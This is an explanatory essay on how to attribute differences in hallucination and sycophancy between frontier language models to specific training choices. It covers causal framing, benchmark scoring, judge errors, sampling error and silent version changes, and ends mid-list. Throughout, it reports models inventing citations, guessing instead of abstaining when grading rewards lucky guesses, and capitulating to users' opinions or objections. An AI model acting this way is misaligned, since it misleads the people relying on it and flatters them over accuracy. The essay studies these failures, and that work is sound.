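# Attributing honesty differences between frontier language models to specific training choices

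## What it means to say that a training choice caused a difference in honesty

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, differ in how often they state falsehoods and how readily they give way to the user. Researchers discuss both as matters of honesty, though a model can do either without intending to deceive. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented citation. Sycophancy is favouring a user's views or self-image over accuracy or candour.

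An attribution claim is a statement that a named training choice caused some or all of a measured difference in honesty between models. A training choice is a decision a developer makes about data, objective, reward or the order of stages while producing a model's weights.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links in reports that Google's and OpenAI's "deep research" products had written for the same 100 queries. These products search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. The researchers counted a link as hallucinated if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. By that count, 13.3% of the 11,309 links from Google's product, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, were hallucinated, compared with 3.5% of the 4,121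 links from OpenAI's.

Suppose a commentator reads the two figures and writes that reinforcement learning taught Gemini to make up sources. (In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.) The products date from 2025, and the problem may have shrunk since. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports an analysis, not peer reviewed, in which the newest models rarely or never cited nonexistent academic sources. The commentator's reasoning is still common, and it treats three separate claims as one.

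### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that these two products, as sold, behave differently on these questions. Rao and colleagues' counts support it directly, and it is all that someone choosing which assistant to buy needs to know.

A claim about weights goes further, because it implies that the two models would still differ if given the same instructions, search results and settings. The same study gives reason to hesitate over such a claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 4.8% of its links with an ordinary single search instead of the deep research product. If both systems use the same weights, as their shared name suggests but only Google can confirm, the change in setup moved the rate by 8.5 points, nearly as much as the 9.8-point gap between the two companies' products. The order of the companies also reverses among the single-search systems, where four OpenAI models had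 rates between 5.4% and 8.8%, though on only 296 to 402 links each.

The strongest claim is that a specific training choice caused the difference. Even if someone tested both sets of weights in identical surroundings and still found a gap, that would not show which choice caused it, because the two companies' training differs in data, model size, rewards and much else that neither has published. Rao and colleagues guess that OpenAI's rate is lower because its product may restrict citations to pages it has visited, but they add that they cannot verify this without access to the internal architecture. Their guess concerns how the product handles links, not reinforcement learning.

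The web essay *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* opens by saying that OpenAI "appears to have tuned" o3-pro, o4-mini and GPT-4o to be overconfident. Its evidence is a set of published scores, from OpenAI and independent leaderboards, on which newer models hallucinate more than older ones. The word "tuned" attributes this behaviour to training, but the scores measure only the behaviour and can't establish its cause alone. OpenAI's system card for o3, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, makes the more modest claim that o3 tends to make more claims overall, and so makes both more accurate and more inaccurate ones. That describes the behaviour behind the score but doesn't identify which part of training, if any, produced it.

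### What happens between raw text and an answer

To judge a claim that a training choice caused a difference in honesty, one has to know the stages of training. Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Most of the model's factual knowledge, and most of the gaps in it, come from this stage. Many developers then add mid-training, a loose term that generally means further training on the same prediction task with a smaller and more selective mixture of data, such as one with more mathematics, code or long documents.

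Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model on example prompts and responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using responses written by humans or existing models. The examples teach the model how to respond as well as what to say. If every example answers confidently, SFT gives the model no training in abstention, which means declining to answer or saying it does not know.

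Preference optimization trains a model on judgements of which response is better. One method fits a separate reward model to these judgements, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model against the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, trains the language model on the compared pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods teach the model to produce the kinds of responses judges prefer, which may include responses that express agreement.

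In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker scores the final answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running a program against tests. The scoring rule matters a good deal for honesty because if a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* similarly argues that models will keep learning to guess as long as the main benchmark scoreboards reward lucky guesses.

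"Reinforcement learning" is too broad a term to identify a specific cause. It covers training on human preferences and training on checked answers, and one run can mix the two. OpenAI's considerations for rewards include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI writes that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour at the end of training. A commentator who blames reinforcement learning for a difference in honesty might mean the whole stage, one of those signals, or the weight on it, and each claim calls for a different experiment.

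The deployment stack is everything between the weights and the user. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation), sampling settings that control how random the output is, and routing, which sends a query to one of several models. It also includes filters, memory of earlier conversations, search and other tools. Any part of the stack can change the answer without changing the weights.

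A training choice and a deployment setting can cause the same change in a model's behavior. *The Reasoning Trap* (Li, 2025) studied tool hallucination by giving models tasks with either no tools or only irrelevant ones. Strengthening a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning increased hallucination as its task performance improved. Switching a model from direct answers to step-by-step thinking also increased hallucination, with no further training. If an outsider sees a "reasoning" product hallucinate more than its predecessor, the cause could be the training, the switch to step-by-step thinking, or both.

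### The causal question in symbols

Let Y(r, d, m) be the measured rate of some behaviour under training recipe r, deployment stack d and measure m. The measure includes the questions and the scoring rule. In the opening case, Y is 13.3% when r is whatever training Google used to produce the weights, d is Google's deep research product, and m is the share of links that were dead and unarchived on those 100 queries.

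Write r′ for a recipe that matches r in every element except one. The effect of that one choice is

Y(r′, d, m) − Y(r, d, m).

A comparison of two companies' products gives something else:

Y(r₂, d₂, m) − Y(r₁, d₁, m).

Both the recipe and the stack have changed. On paper one can split the gap by adding and subtracting a middle term, the rate for the first company's weights inside the second company's stack:

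[Y(r₂, d₂, m) − Y(r₁, d₂, m)] + [Y(r₁, d₂, m) − Y(r₁, d₁, m)].

The left-hand bracket measures the contribution of the weights, and the right-hand one that of the stack. Outsiders can seldom run the middle system, because companies rarely let their weights run inside a rival's product. Even with a result from that system, the left-hand bracket would still measure the effect of replacing one entire training recipe with another.

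This is the standard framework of causal inference in different notation. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) writes Y(a) for the outcome that would follow if a developer set some component to a, where the component could be a data mixture, a prompt template or a routing rule. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to whole stages of training. It defines the effect of a stage as Y(1) − Y(0), the final model's behaviour with the stage minus its behaviour had the stage's updates never happened. Any finished model shows only one of these two outcomes, so the other has to come from a further training run or an estimate. The estimate Zhang and colleagues propose uses the step-by-step record of the run's updates, which only the developer has for a commercial model.

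The symbols also require us to specify the alternative recipe being compared, which attribution claims often omit. One alternative is to remove reinforcement learning altogether, and another is to keep it but give partial credit for "I don't know." These two changes could move the hallucination rate in opposite directions.

*Rewriting History* (2025), which describes a method for editing pretraining data and retraining to see what changes, defines a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled intervention. It also warns that the factor changed need not be the only cause. Showing that a reward contributed to an honesty gap therefore does not rule out a contribution from the data.

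### Confounds, bundles, ablations and interactions

A confound is a factor that influences both which system receives a treatment and how that system scores, so the factor's effect appears to be the treatment's. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router that sends harder queries to a larger model, which makes the larger model look worse in the logs. More data of the same kind does not remove the bias. They note that when automated judges favour long responses, additional examples only make the biased estimate more precise.

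For attribution claims, the relevant confound is usually the developer. If released models known to have had heavy RLVR hallucinate at a different rate from those without it, RLVR may not be the cause, because a company that can afford heavy RLVR may also have newer data, larger models and different search tools. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) distinguishes selection from intervention, using language models trained on strings from simple random generators. Selecting datasets that happen to have a property also selects the generators likely to produce such datasets, whereas imposing the property by intervention breaks that link. Sorting released models by their known training is a form of selection, and including more models doesn't change that.

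A bundled change is a set of training or deployment changes that a developer makes together, so outsiders can't separate their effects. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model markedly more sycophantic, combined a new reward from user feedback with changes to memory and fresher data. Flagship releases bundle far more changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the September 2026 model to investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a fine-tune of an earlier one, so it differs from its predecessor in pretraining as well as in everything after it.

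An ablation addresses this problem by retraining with one ingredient removed or changed and the rest held fixed. A developer might continue training twice from the same checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, using the same prompts and number of steps, once with the user-feedback reward and once without. Testing both models in the same deployment stack yields Y(r′, d, m) − Y(r, d, m) more or less by construction.

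However, an ablation measures a training choice's effect with the rest of the recipe held at one particular setting. An interaction exists when the effect of one element depends on the setting of another. In a hypothetical example, a model trained with a strong reward for accuracy and no user-feedback reward is sycophantic in 10% of test conversations. Adding the feedback reward raises this to 11%, weakening the accuracy reward instead raises it to 12%, and doing both raises it to 20%. The feedback reward therefore adds one point or eight, depending on the strength of the accuracy reward, and no single share of the ten-point rise can be attributed to it. An ablation that kept the accuracy reward strong would find only the one-point effect and suggest that the feedback reward was nearly harmless.

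Interactions can also occur between r and d. In the link counts, Google's systems did worse than OpenAI's in deep research but somewhat better in single search. This reversal would be expected if the effect of the weights depended on the product around them, but it is weak evidence for that because the OpenAI models differed between the two settings.

### One finished model, or the average training run

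The order of the data and the answers a model tries during reinforcement learning vary by chance from run to run, though developers control part of this variation with a number called the random seed. Two runs of the same recipe can therefore produce models that behave differently, which gives "the effect of a training choice" two meanings.

Saying that a training choice caused a difference in honesty can mean that a particular finished model would have behaved differently had its developer chosen otherwise. It can also mean that the choice changes the average rate of a behavior, such as hallucination, over many runs of the same training recipe. Suppose that a new reward raises the hallucination rate by two points on average, while individual runs vary by three points in either direction. Some models trained with the reward will then hallucinate less than some trained without it, so comparing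 a single pair of models could wrongly suggest that the reward reduces hallucination.

Zhang and colleagues try to explain a particular model, and criticise much earlier work on tracing behaviour to training data for describing only an "average model". Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, regard explaining a particular model and describing the average one as separate questions that researchers often conflate. Reshuffling the data and retraining addresses the question about the average model, while the question about a particular model is how the data shaped a single completed run. They point out that averaging over seeds is a decision to treat the differences between runs as noise.

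Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. A developer choosing a reward for its next model wants to know the average effect. An investigator who wants to know why one released product flattered its users needs to explain a single run, and an average over other, unreleased runs can only partly do that.

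## Measuring the difference that is to be explained

Explanations of one finished model and of the average training run both start from a measured difference, and the size of that difference depends on how the tester counts. For example, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

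| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, per question attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, per question not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

Any of the three error rates could be called "the hallucination rate". Per question, o4-mini's error rate is nearly three times as high as gpt-5-thinking-mini's. Per attempt, which excludes abstentions, it is only 1.4 times as high (75 errors in 99 answers, against 26 in 48). The bottom row divides errors by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including abstentions, so it shows how often a model without the right answer gave a wrong one rather than abstaining. By this measure, o4-mini almost never abstained. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy alone, the figure most leaderboards use.

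Most of the per-question gap comes from how often the two models answer. The error rate per question is the share of questions attempted times the error rate per attempt. If o4-mini had attempted only 48% of the questions and kept its 76% error rate per attempt, it would have been wrong on 36% of all questions, which would shrink the 49-point gap by 39 points. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had instead attempted 99% of the questions at its own error rate per attempt, the gap would have shrunk by 28 points. Neither figure isolates the effect of answering less often, because a model that abstains presumably skips the questions it is least sure of, which lowers its error rate per attempt without any gain in knowledge.

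Accuracy is also a flawed measure of knowledge, because it depends on how often a model guesses. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 of every 100 questions, and guessing two of those correctly would have brought its accuracy level with o4-mini's. When someone credits a training choice with cutting hallucinations by two-thirds, the model may have learned few new facts but a lot about when to say "I don't know".

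### The confidence at which answering pays

Scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing. In OpenAI's accompanying paper, Adam Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

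The proof establishes an incentive. It does not show that OpenAI trained o4-mini against such scores, or that the incentive accounts for the 75%.

Now let a wrong answer cost t/(1−t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1, while a right answer still earns 1 and abstaining 0. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1−p) · t/(1−t).

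Multiplying by 1−t, which is positive and so leaves the sign alone, gives p(1−t) − (1−p)t, and this simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when the model's confidence p exceeds t. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 to a penalty of 3, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which does not match its own formula.)

With a penalty of 1 point per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 points per hundred SimpleQA questions and o4-mini scores −51. A penalty of about 0.04 points makes the two level, and any larger penalty puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. But rescoring old answers this way is unfair to a model that wasn't told about the penalty, because guessing is reasonable when errors aren't penalized.

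Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the threshold, the penalty and the score for "I don't know" in each question, including in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, not only in specialised hallucination tests. They argue that a single model could then come out best at every threshold, by answering when it is confident enough and abstaining otherwise. When the threshold is hidden, they argue, accuracy trades off against errors and no single model is best in general, unless it is always right.

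The open rubric would also help outside investigators look for a cause, because they could ask two models the same questions at several thresholds. If the model that guesses more often starts to abstain on most of the questions it had been getting wrong, it already had a usable estimate of its own uncertainty, and much of the original gap came from its default willingness to answer. If it keeps guessing, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may estimate its confidence badly or may not follow the instruction.

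A hallucination rate thus depends on what a model knows, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and how much confidence it needs before answering, and different training choices can affect each of these. Pretraining data affects what the model knows. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate of a model that has only been pretrained and whose confidence matches its accuracy. The bound is roughly the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. Reinforcement learning may affect the match between confidence and accuracy. The paper reprints OpenAI's plots of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, and describes the earlier model as the well-calibrated one. Fine-tuning examples that never abstain, or a reward that scores abstention as failure,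 could lower the confidence a model needs before answering.

### A different leader on each hallucination measure

Current leaderboards show the same problem at the frontier. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, ranks models on its AA-Omniscience benchmark by accuracy, hallucination rate and an index from −100 to 100. The index rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does neither for refusals, so a score of 0 means the model gave as many right answers as wrong ones. The table shows which model led on each measure in the company's results from earlier in 2026 and in its results after the September release of GPT-6 Astra.

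| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | After GPT-6 Astra's release |
|---|---|---|
| Highest index | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-6 Astra (high), 44 |
| Highest accuracy | GPT-5.5 (xhigh), 57% | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Grok 4.20, 17% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |

Judging by its name, MiniCPM5-1B has only about a billion parameters, so it is unlikely to know the answers to hard factual questions. Its 1% more likely comes from declining nearly all of them.

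The index separates such a model from a knowledgeable one, but two models can still reach about the same index with different mixes of right, wrong and declined answers. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, one point behind GPT-6 Astra. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its range and zero point suggest, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on about 67% of questions, wrong on about 24% and declined about 9%. GPT-6 Astra was outside the top three on accuracy, so it was right on at most 65% and, on the same assumption, wrong on at most 21%. From these results, one commentator could ask what Anthropic did to make its model know more, and another could ask what it did to make its model err more.

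When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that more parameters and pretraining compute may have enabled Grok 4 to achieve the highest accuracy. This explanation is plausible for accuracy, but it doesn't account for the hallucination ranking, where Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at 28%, less than a third of the rate for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Artificial Analysis has also relabelled the benchmark version 1.1 and now reports a "Net Score", so the figures in the table may not be comparable with later ones.

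On other benchmarks, hallucination means a different behaviour. The company Vectara gives each model a set of articles to summarise and reports the percentage of summaries that its commercial hallucination detector flags as unsupported by the article. The models have the facts in front of them, so a gap between them on this test is weak evidence of a difference in what they remember from pretraining. A gap in invented citations, like the one between the two deep research products, would likewise be weak evidence of a difference in how faithfully models summarise. A training choice that improves one of these behaviours could leave the others unchanged.

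### What the main sycophancy tests measure

Sycophancy tests differ at least as much. SycEval (Fanous et al., 2025) tests whether a model changes its answer to a mathematics or medical question when the user objects, and classifies the answers before and after the objection as right or wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal et al., 2026) describes SycEval's objections as having four strengths: a bare objection, then versions that add in turn a claim of expertise, a made-up justification and a fake citation. A change from right to wrong counts as regressive sycophancy, and a change from wrong to right counts as progressive. Regressive sycophancy is the harmful kind, but a total that pools the two can also rise because a model accepted more good corrections.

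A 2023 set of tests by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model agrees with a user's opinions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which applies all three tests discussed here to models at different stages of training, explains the format. The user describes their background and core beliefs, presents an argument, and asks which of two stances the model supports. The score is the share of responses that match the user's view. No answer is objectively correct, and the model has not given one beforehand. A match can also be a coincidence, because a model that always takes the liberal side will agree with every liberal user.

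ELEPHANT, by Cheng and colleagues, measures social sycophancy, which means excessively protecting a user's self-image. It gives a model open-ended requests for advice and reports the fraction of replies that another language model judges sycophantic.

These tests measure different failures. Deference is moving towards an answer or opinion that the user has stated, and capitulation is abandoning an answer already given because the user objects. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measure both by comparing conditions. For deference, they switch the view that the user states and see how far the model's verdict follows, so that coincidental agreement isn't counted as deference. For capitulation, they compare the effect of an objection with that of a neutral remark that the user has been looking at the question again this evening. They need the neutral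 remark because models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. An early checkpoint of the open model OLMo-3 7B abandoned the verdict that the researchers had written for it 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone. Without that control, a tester would have counted all of these changes as sycophancy.

### How wording and answer format reorder the models

If sycophancy were a single trait that models have to different degrees, any sensible test should rank them in roughly the same order. Huang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, with about 760,000 controlled runs on eleven closed frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each run replays a short conversation that contains a question, the model's answer, one scripted line from the user and a request to answer again. A matched control omits only the user's line. The effect of a line is the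 share of answers that change with it minus the share that change without it, which again corrects for spontaneous changes.

The scripted lines fall into two families. In an opinion line, the user asserts the opposite verdict, for instance that they are fairly confident the action was acceptable. In a dispute line, the user challenges the answer without offering another. On 240 short moral scenarios, the different opinion lines ranked the models in similar orders (an average rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical order), as did the polite dispute lines (0.88). Between the two families there was almost no correlation (−0.01). GPT-5-mini shifted most under the opinion, by 38.1 percentage points, but by only 4.7 under a hedged dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted by 2.9 points under the opinion and 15.2 under the dispute. Which of these two models is more sycophantic therefore depends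 on what the user says, and an attribution claim about why GPT-5-mini shifts more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 must also account for the gap reversing when one line of the prompt changes.

The correlation also depends on the form of the answer. The figures above come from free replies that end in a fixed verdict line. When Huang and Zhang asked for yes or no instead, the correlation between the two families rose to 0.65. Part of that agreement arises because pressure makes many of the models say "no" more often whatever the question. The researchers asked both whether the action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, so that a "no" meant opposite verdicts in the two cases, and still found a shift towards "no" of up to 26.4 points. Counting only the phrasing in which a changed verdict is a "yes" lowers the correlation to 0.34. The correlations cover ten of the models because the researchers added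 GPT-6 Astra after fixing their main tests.

On a separate set of arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both changed their answers often under pressure, but in different ways. Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. It showed written working in 15% of control replies and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite lines, and most of the replies with working ended on the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without recalculating. When it showed no working, it switched 98% of the time under the fairly confident opinion, and under that line it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. A flip rate alone therefore can't show whether a training choice improved honesty by leading a model to recheck its work or reduced it by leading the model to give in.

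Flip rates also vary with what a model knows. Huang and Zhang asked each moral question 21 times without pressure to measure how evenly a model's answers split. A mild opposing opinion moved the models about 40 points more on questions where the split was close than on questions they always answered the same way. If better pretraining data left a model with closely split answers on fewer questions, its average flip rate would therefore fall even if it treated users exactly as before. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by recording how far the model's own answer was ahead of the alternatives separately from whether the model flipped.

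Small details of a test can have effects as large as the differences between models. SycEval reported more sycophancy on mathematics questions when the objection came before the model's answer (61.75%) than when it came after (56.52%), and attributed the difference to timing. Gupta and colleagues noticed that, at the two weaker strengths of objection, only the early objection named a particular answer, so they added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models adopted the user's answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. With naming held constant, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

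Moving the instruction to reply with a single letter from the user's objection into the original question raised caving by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B on the same 36 questions. These are small open models, and frontier models may be less sensitive. Still, a benchmark with one fixed template could rank two models by how they react to the placement of an instruction, and readers couldn't tell this from the scores.

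### Errors by model judges

Testers usually can't read thousands of free-form answers, so they have a language model grade them, and the grader makes mistakes. Kalai and colleagues point out that model graders sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct, which raises the scores of models that bluff. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues at Vectara, cites limitations in current hallucination detection as a reason for the team's further work on measurement.

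How much a judge's errors distort the comparison depends on whether it errs equally for both models. If a judge catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, two models with true rates of 12% and 8% get measured rates of 15.2% and 11.8%. Both numbers are too high, and the gap has shrunk from 4 points to 3.4, but the order is right. If both models instead hallucinate on 8% of questions, and the judge wrongly flags 9% of one model's sound answers because of that model's style but still 5% of the other's, the measured rates are 15.5% and 11.8%, a gap of 3.7 points even though the true rates are equal.

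A judge's reliability varies by task. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.88 between judges for sycophancy in debates, but only 0.36 where the user's question rested on a false assumption. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with the majority at 0.70, while pairs of people agreed with each other at 0.63 on average, so the judge was about as reliable as a person. The sample is small, though, and covers only one judge on one task.

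Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers removes the need for a judge. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, does this and accepts a less realistic test in return. Huang and Zhang's results suggest that the loss of realism is fairly serious, at least for disputes, where the ranking of models changed a good deal with the answer format. A better check for an attribution claim may be to keep the free-form answers, have people label a few hundred from each model, and compare the judge's error rates on the two models.

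### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, a benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. Suppose one model hallucinates on 12% of 500 questions and another on 8% of a separate 500. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.12 × 0.88/500 + 0.08 × 0.92/500) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 0.3 to 7.7 points. The data fit a trivial difference almost as well as one nearly twice the size of the observed gap. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

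Asking both models the same questions usually gives a more precise estimate of the gap, because they tend to get the same ones wrong. Suppose both answer the same 500 questions, and the first gets 60 wrong and the second 40, including 30 that both get wrong. The models then differ on only 40 questions, 30 that only the first got wrong and 10 that only the second got wrong. The gap is still 4 percentage points, but the interval narrows to about 1.5 to 6.5.

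The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not independent of each other. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 answers per question, which gives a better estimate of how often a model caves on that question but reveals little about other questions. A test with 25 questions and 20 answers to each produces 500 data points, but its uncertainty may be close to that of a test with one answer to each of the 25 questions. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared conditions question by question, and Huang and Zhang computed their intervals for the moral scenarios by resampling whole scenarios.

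Choosing which gap to explain after seeing the results makes it more likely that the gap is due to chance. Even if eleven models were all equally honest, we would still expect two or three of their 55 pairs to differ by enough for a 95% interval to exclude zero, and a commentator looking for something to explain would notice those pairs. Retesting the chosen pair on fresh questions guards against this. It takes little effort, and an outsider can do it without the developer's help.

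## Establishing which model version was tested

A retest on fresh questions can confirm a gap between two models only if both model names still refer to the systems originally tested, and they may not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name in OpenAI's API. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. Someone comparing ChatGPT-5 with a rival in each of those months could therefore have reached opposite conclusions, both correct for the system tested at the time.

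### How one name can return different behaviour

The simplest cause of confusion about which version was tested is an alias, a name that the developer can move from one set of weights to another. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while moving it through ten documented releases. A snapshot is one fixed version of the served model, usually with a date in its name.

A model's behaviour can also change without retraining. A company may quantize the model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision to make it cheaper to run. It may also change part of the deployment stack, such as a filter, the routing, the default prompt or the sampling settings.

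Infrastructure faults can also change a model's answers. In September 2025, Anthropic published an engineering account of three bugs that had degraded Claude's answers over the preceding weeks. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third, in a compiler, sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word. Anthropic had not retrained anything. A tester who noticed more errors that August and attributed them to a new training method would have been wrong, however careful the measurement.

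*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes "product drift", where a provider replaces or removes the model behind a name, from "version drift", where the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered. In the notation used earlier, product drift changes the training recipe r and version drift changes the deployment stack d. Only product drift can support an attribution claim, but outside testers cannot tell the two apart. Facchini asked models to make investment decisions about startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, one still answered under its old identifier a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. The model's responses do not show whether the provider had changed the weights.

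### What companies publish about their versions

A silent update changes a served system's behaviour without public disclosure. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how well outsiders can notice such changes from public information. Its Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions in seven groups: version names, changelogs, whether the chatbot and the API match, retirement policies, links between safety evaluations and versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. The paper applies the scorecard to nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21). Four further questions cover seven hosts that serve other companies' models (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

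The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual counts are more useful to a tester than the totals.

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model identifiers | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of an identifier that users can pin | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 |
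| A central map from aliases to current snapshots | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to tie a served response to a published evaluation | 0 |

The zero in the last row affects anyone who relies on a developer's own honesty scores. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not specify which snapshot produced the results. The name gpt-5-thinking-mini in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison appears to be the same kind of label, so an outsider who got a different error rate from the API couldn't tell whether the measurement or the model had changed. Anthropic comes closest to identifying the version it tested. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some dangerous-capability figures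 are the highest across several internal versions. Outsiders still cannot check that the API serves the snapshot it names.

Changelogs are of limited help. Eight of the nine developers keep one, but they mostly cover launches and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in the behaviour of particular versions. None of the seven developers that offer both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

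The company hosting a model can also introduce differences. Azure OpenAI applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI is the only host that publishes the numerical precision at which it serves each model. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that a deployment is identical to the one tested. The other hosts could presumably offer something similar.

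One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the cited passages justified each score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores, but did not score the companies independently. This audit makes unsupported scores less likely, but it doesn't measure how often two raters would agree, which matters most for judgement calls such as whether a vague clause restricts benchmarking. The zeros are probably the most reliable results, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. They also stress that a low score shows a lack of public information and is not evidence of misconduct.

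### Why a pinned snapshot can still vary

Pinning a snapshot avoids the alias problem, but the configuration around the weights can still change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months, using the same settings and account. For each of the 69,600 responses, they recorded the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the backend configuration. The four dated snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under any name.

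Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the code cannot serve as a stable reference for evaluations, which seems right. What the variation means for honesty is less clear, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, and many of the changes may involve hardware or software that barely affects the answers. The codes did provide good evidence that the alias gpt-4o pointed to the August 2024 snapshot, since the two shared 121 codes, or 94% of that snapshot's codes. But OpenAI has deprecated the field that contains the code and omits it from its newer Responses API.

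### Detecting a change from outputs alone

Without reliable identifiers, a tester can look for changes in the model's outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, testing whether two batches of outputs could have come from the same distribution.

1. Collect a reference batch. The tester chooses a set of prompts and samples several answers to each, with fixed settings. For an open model, the reference can come from the published weights. For a closed one, it has to come from the same API at an earlier date.
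2. Sample again later, with the same prompts and settings.
3. Measure the distance between the batches. Let S be the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The distance is

   S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 · S(old, new).

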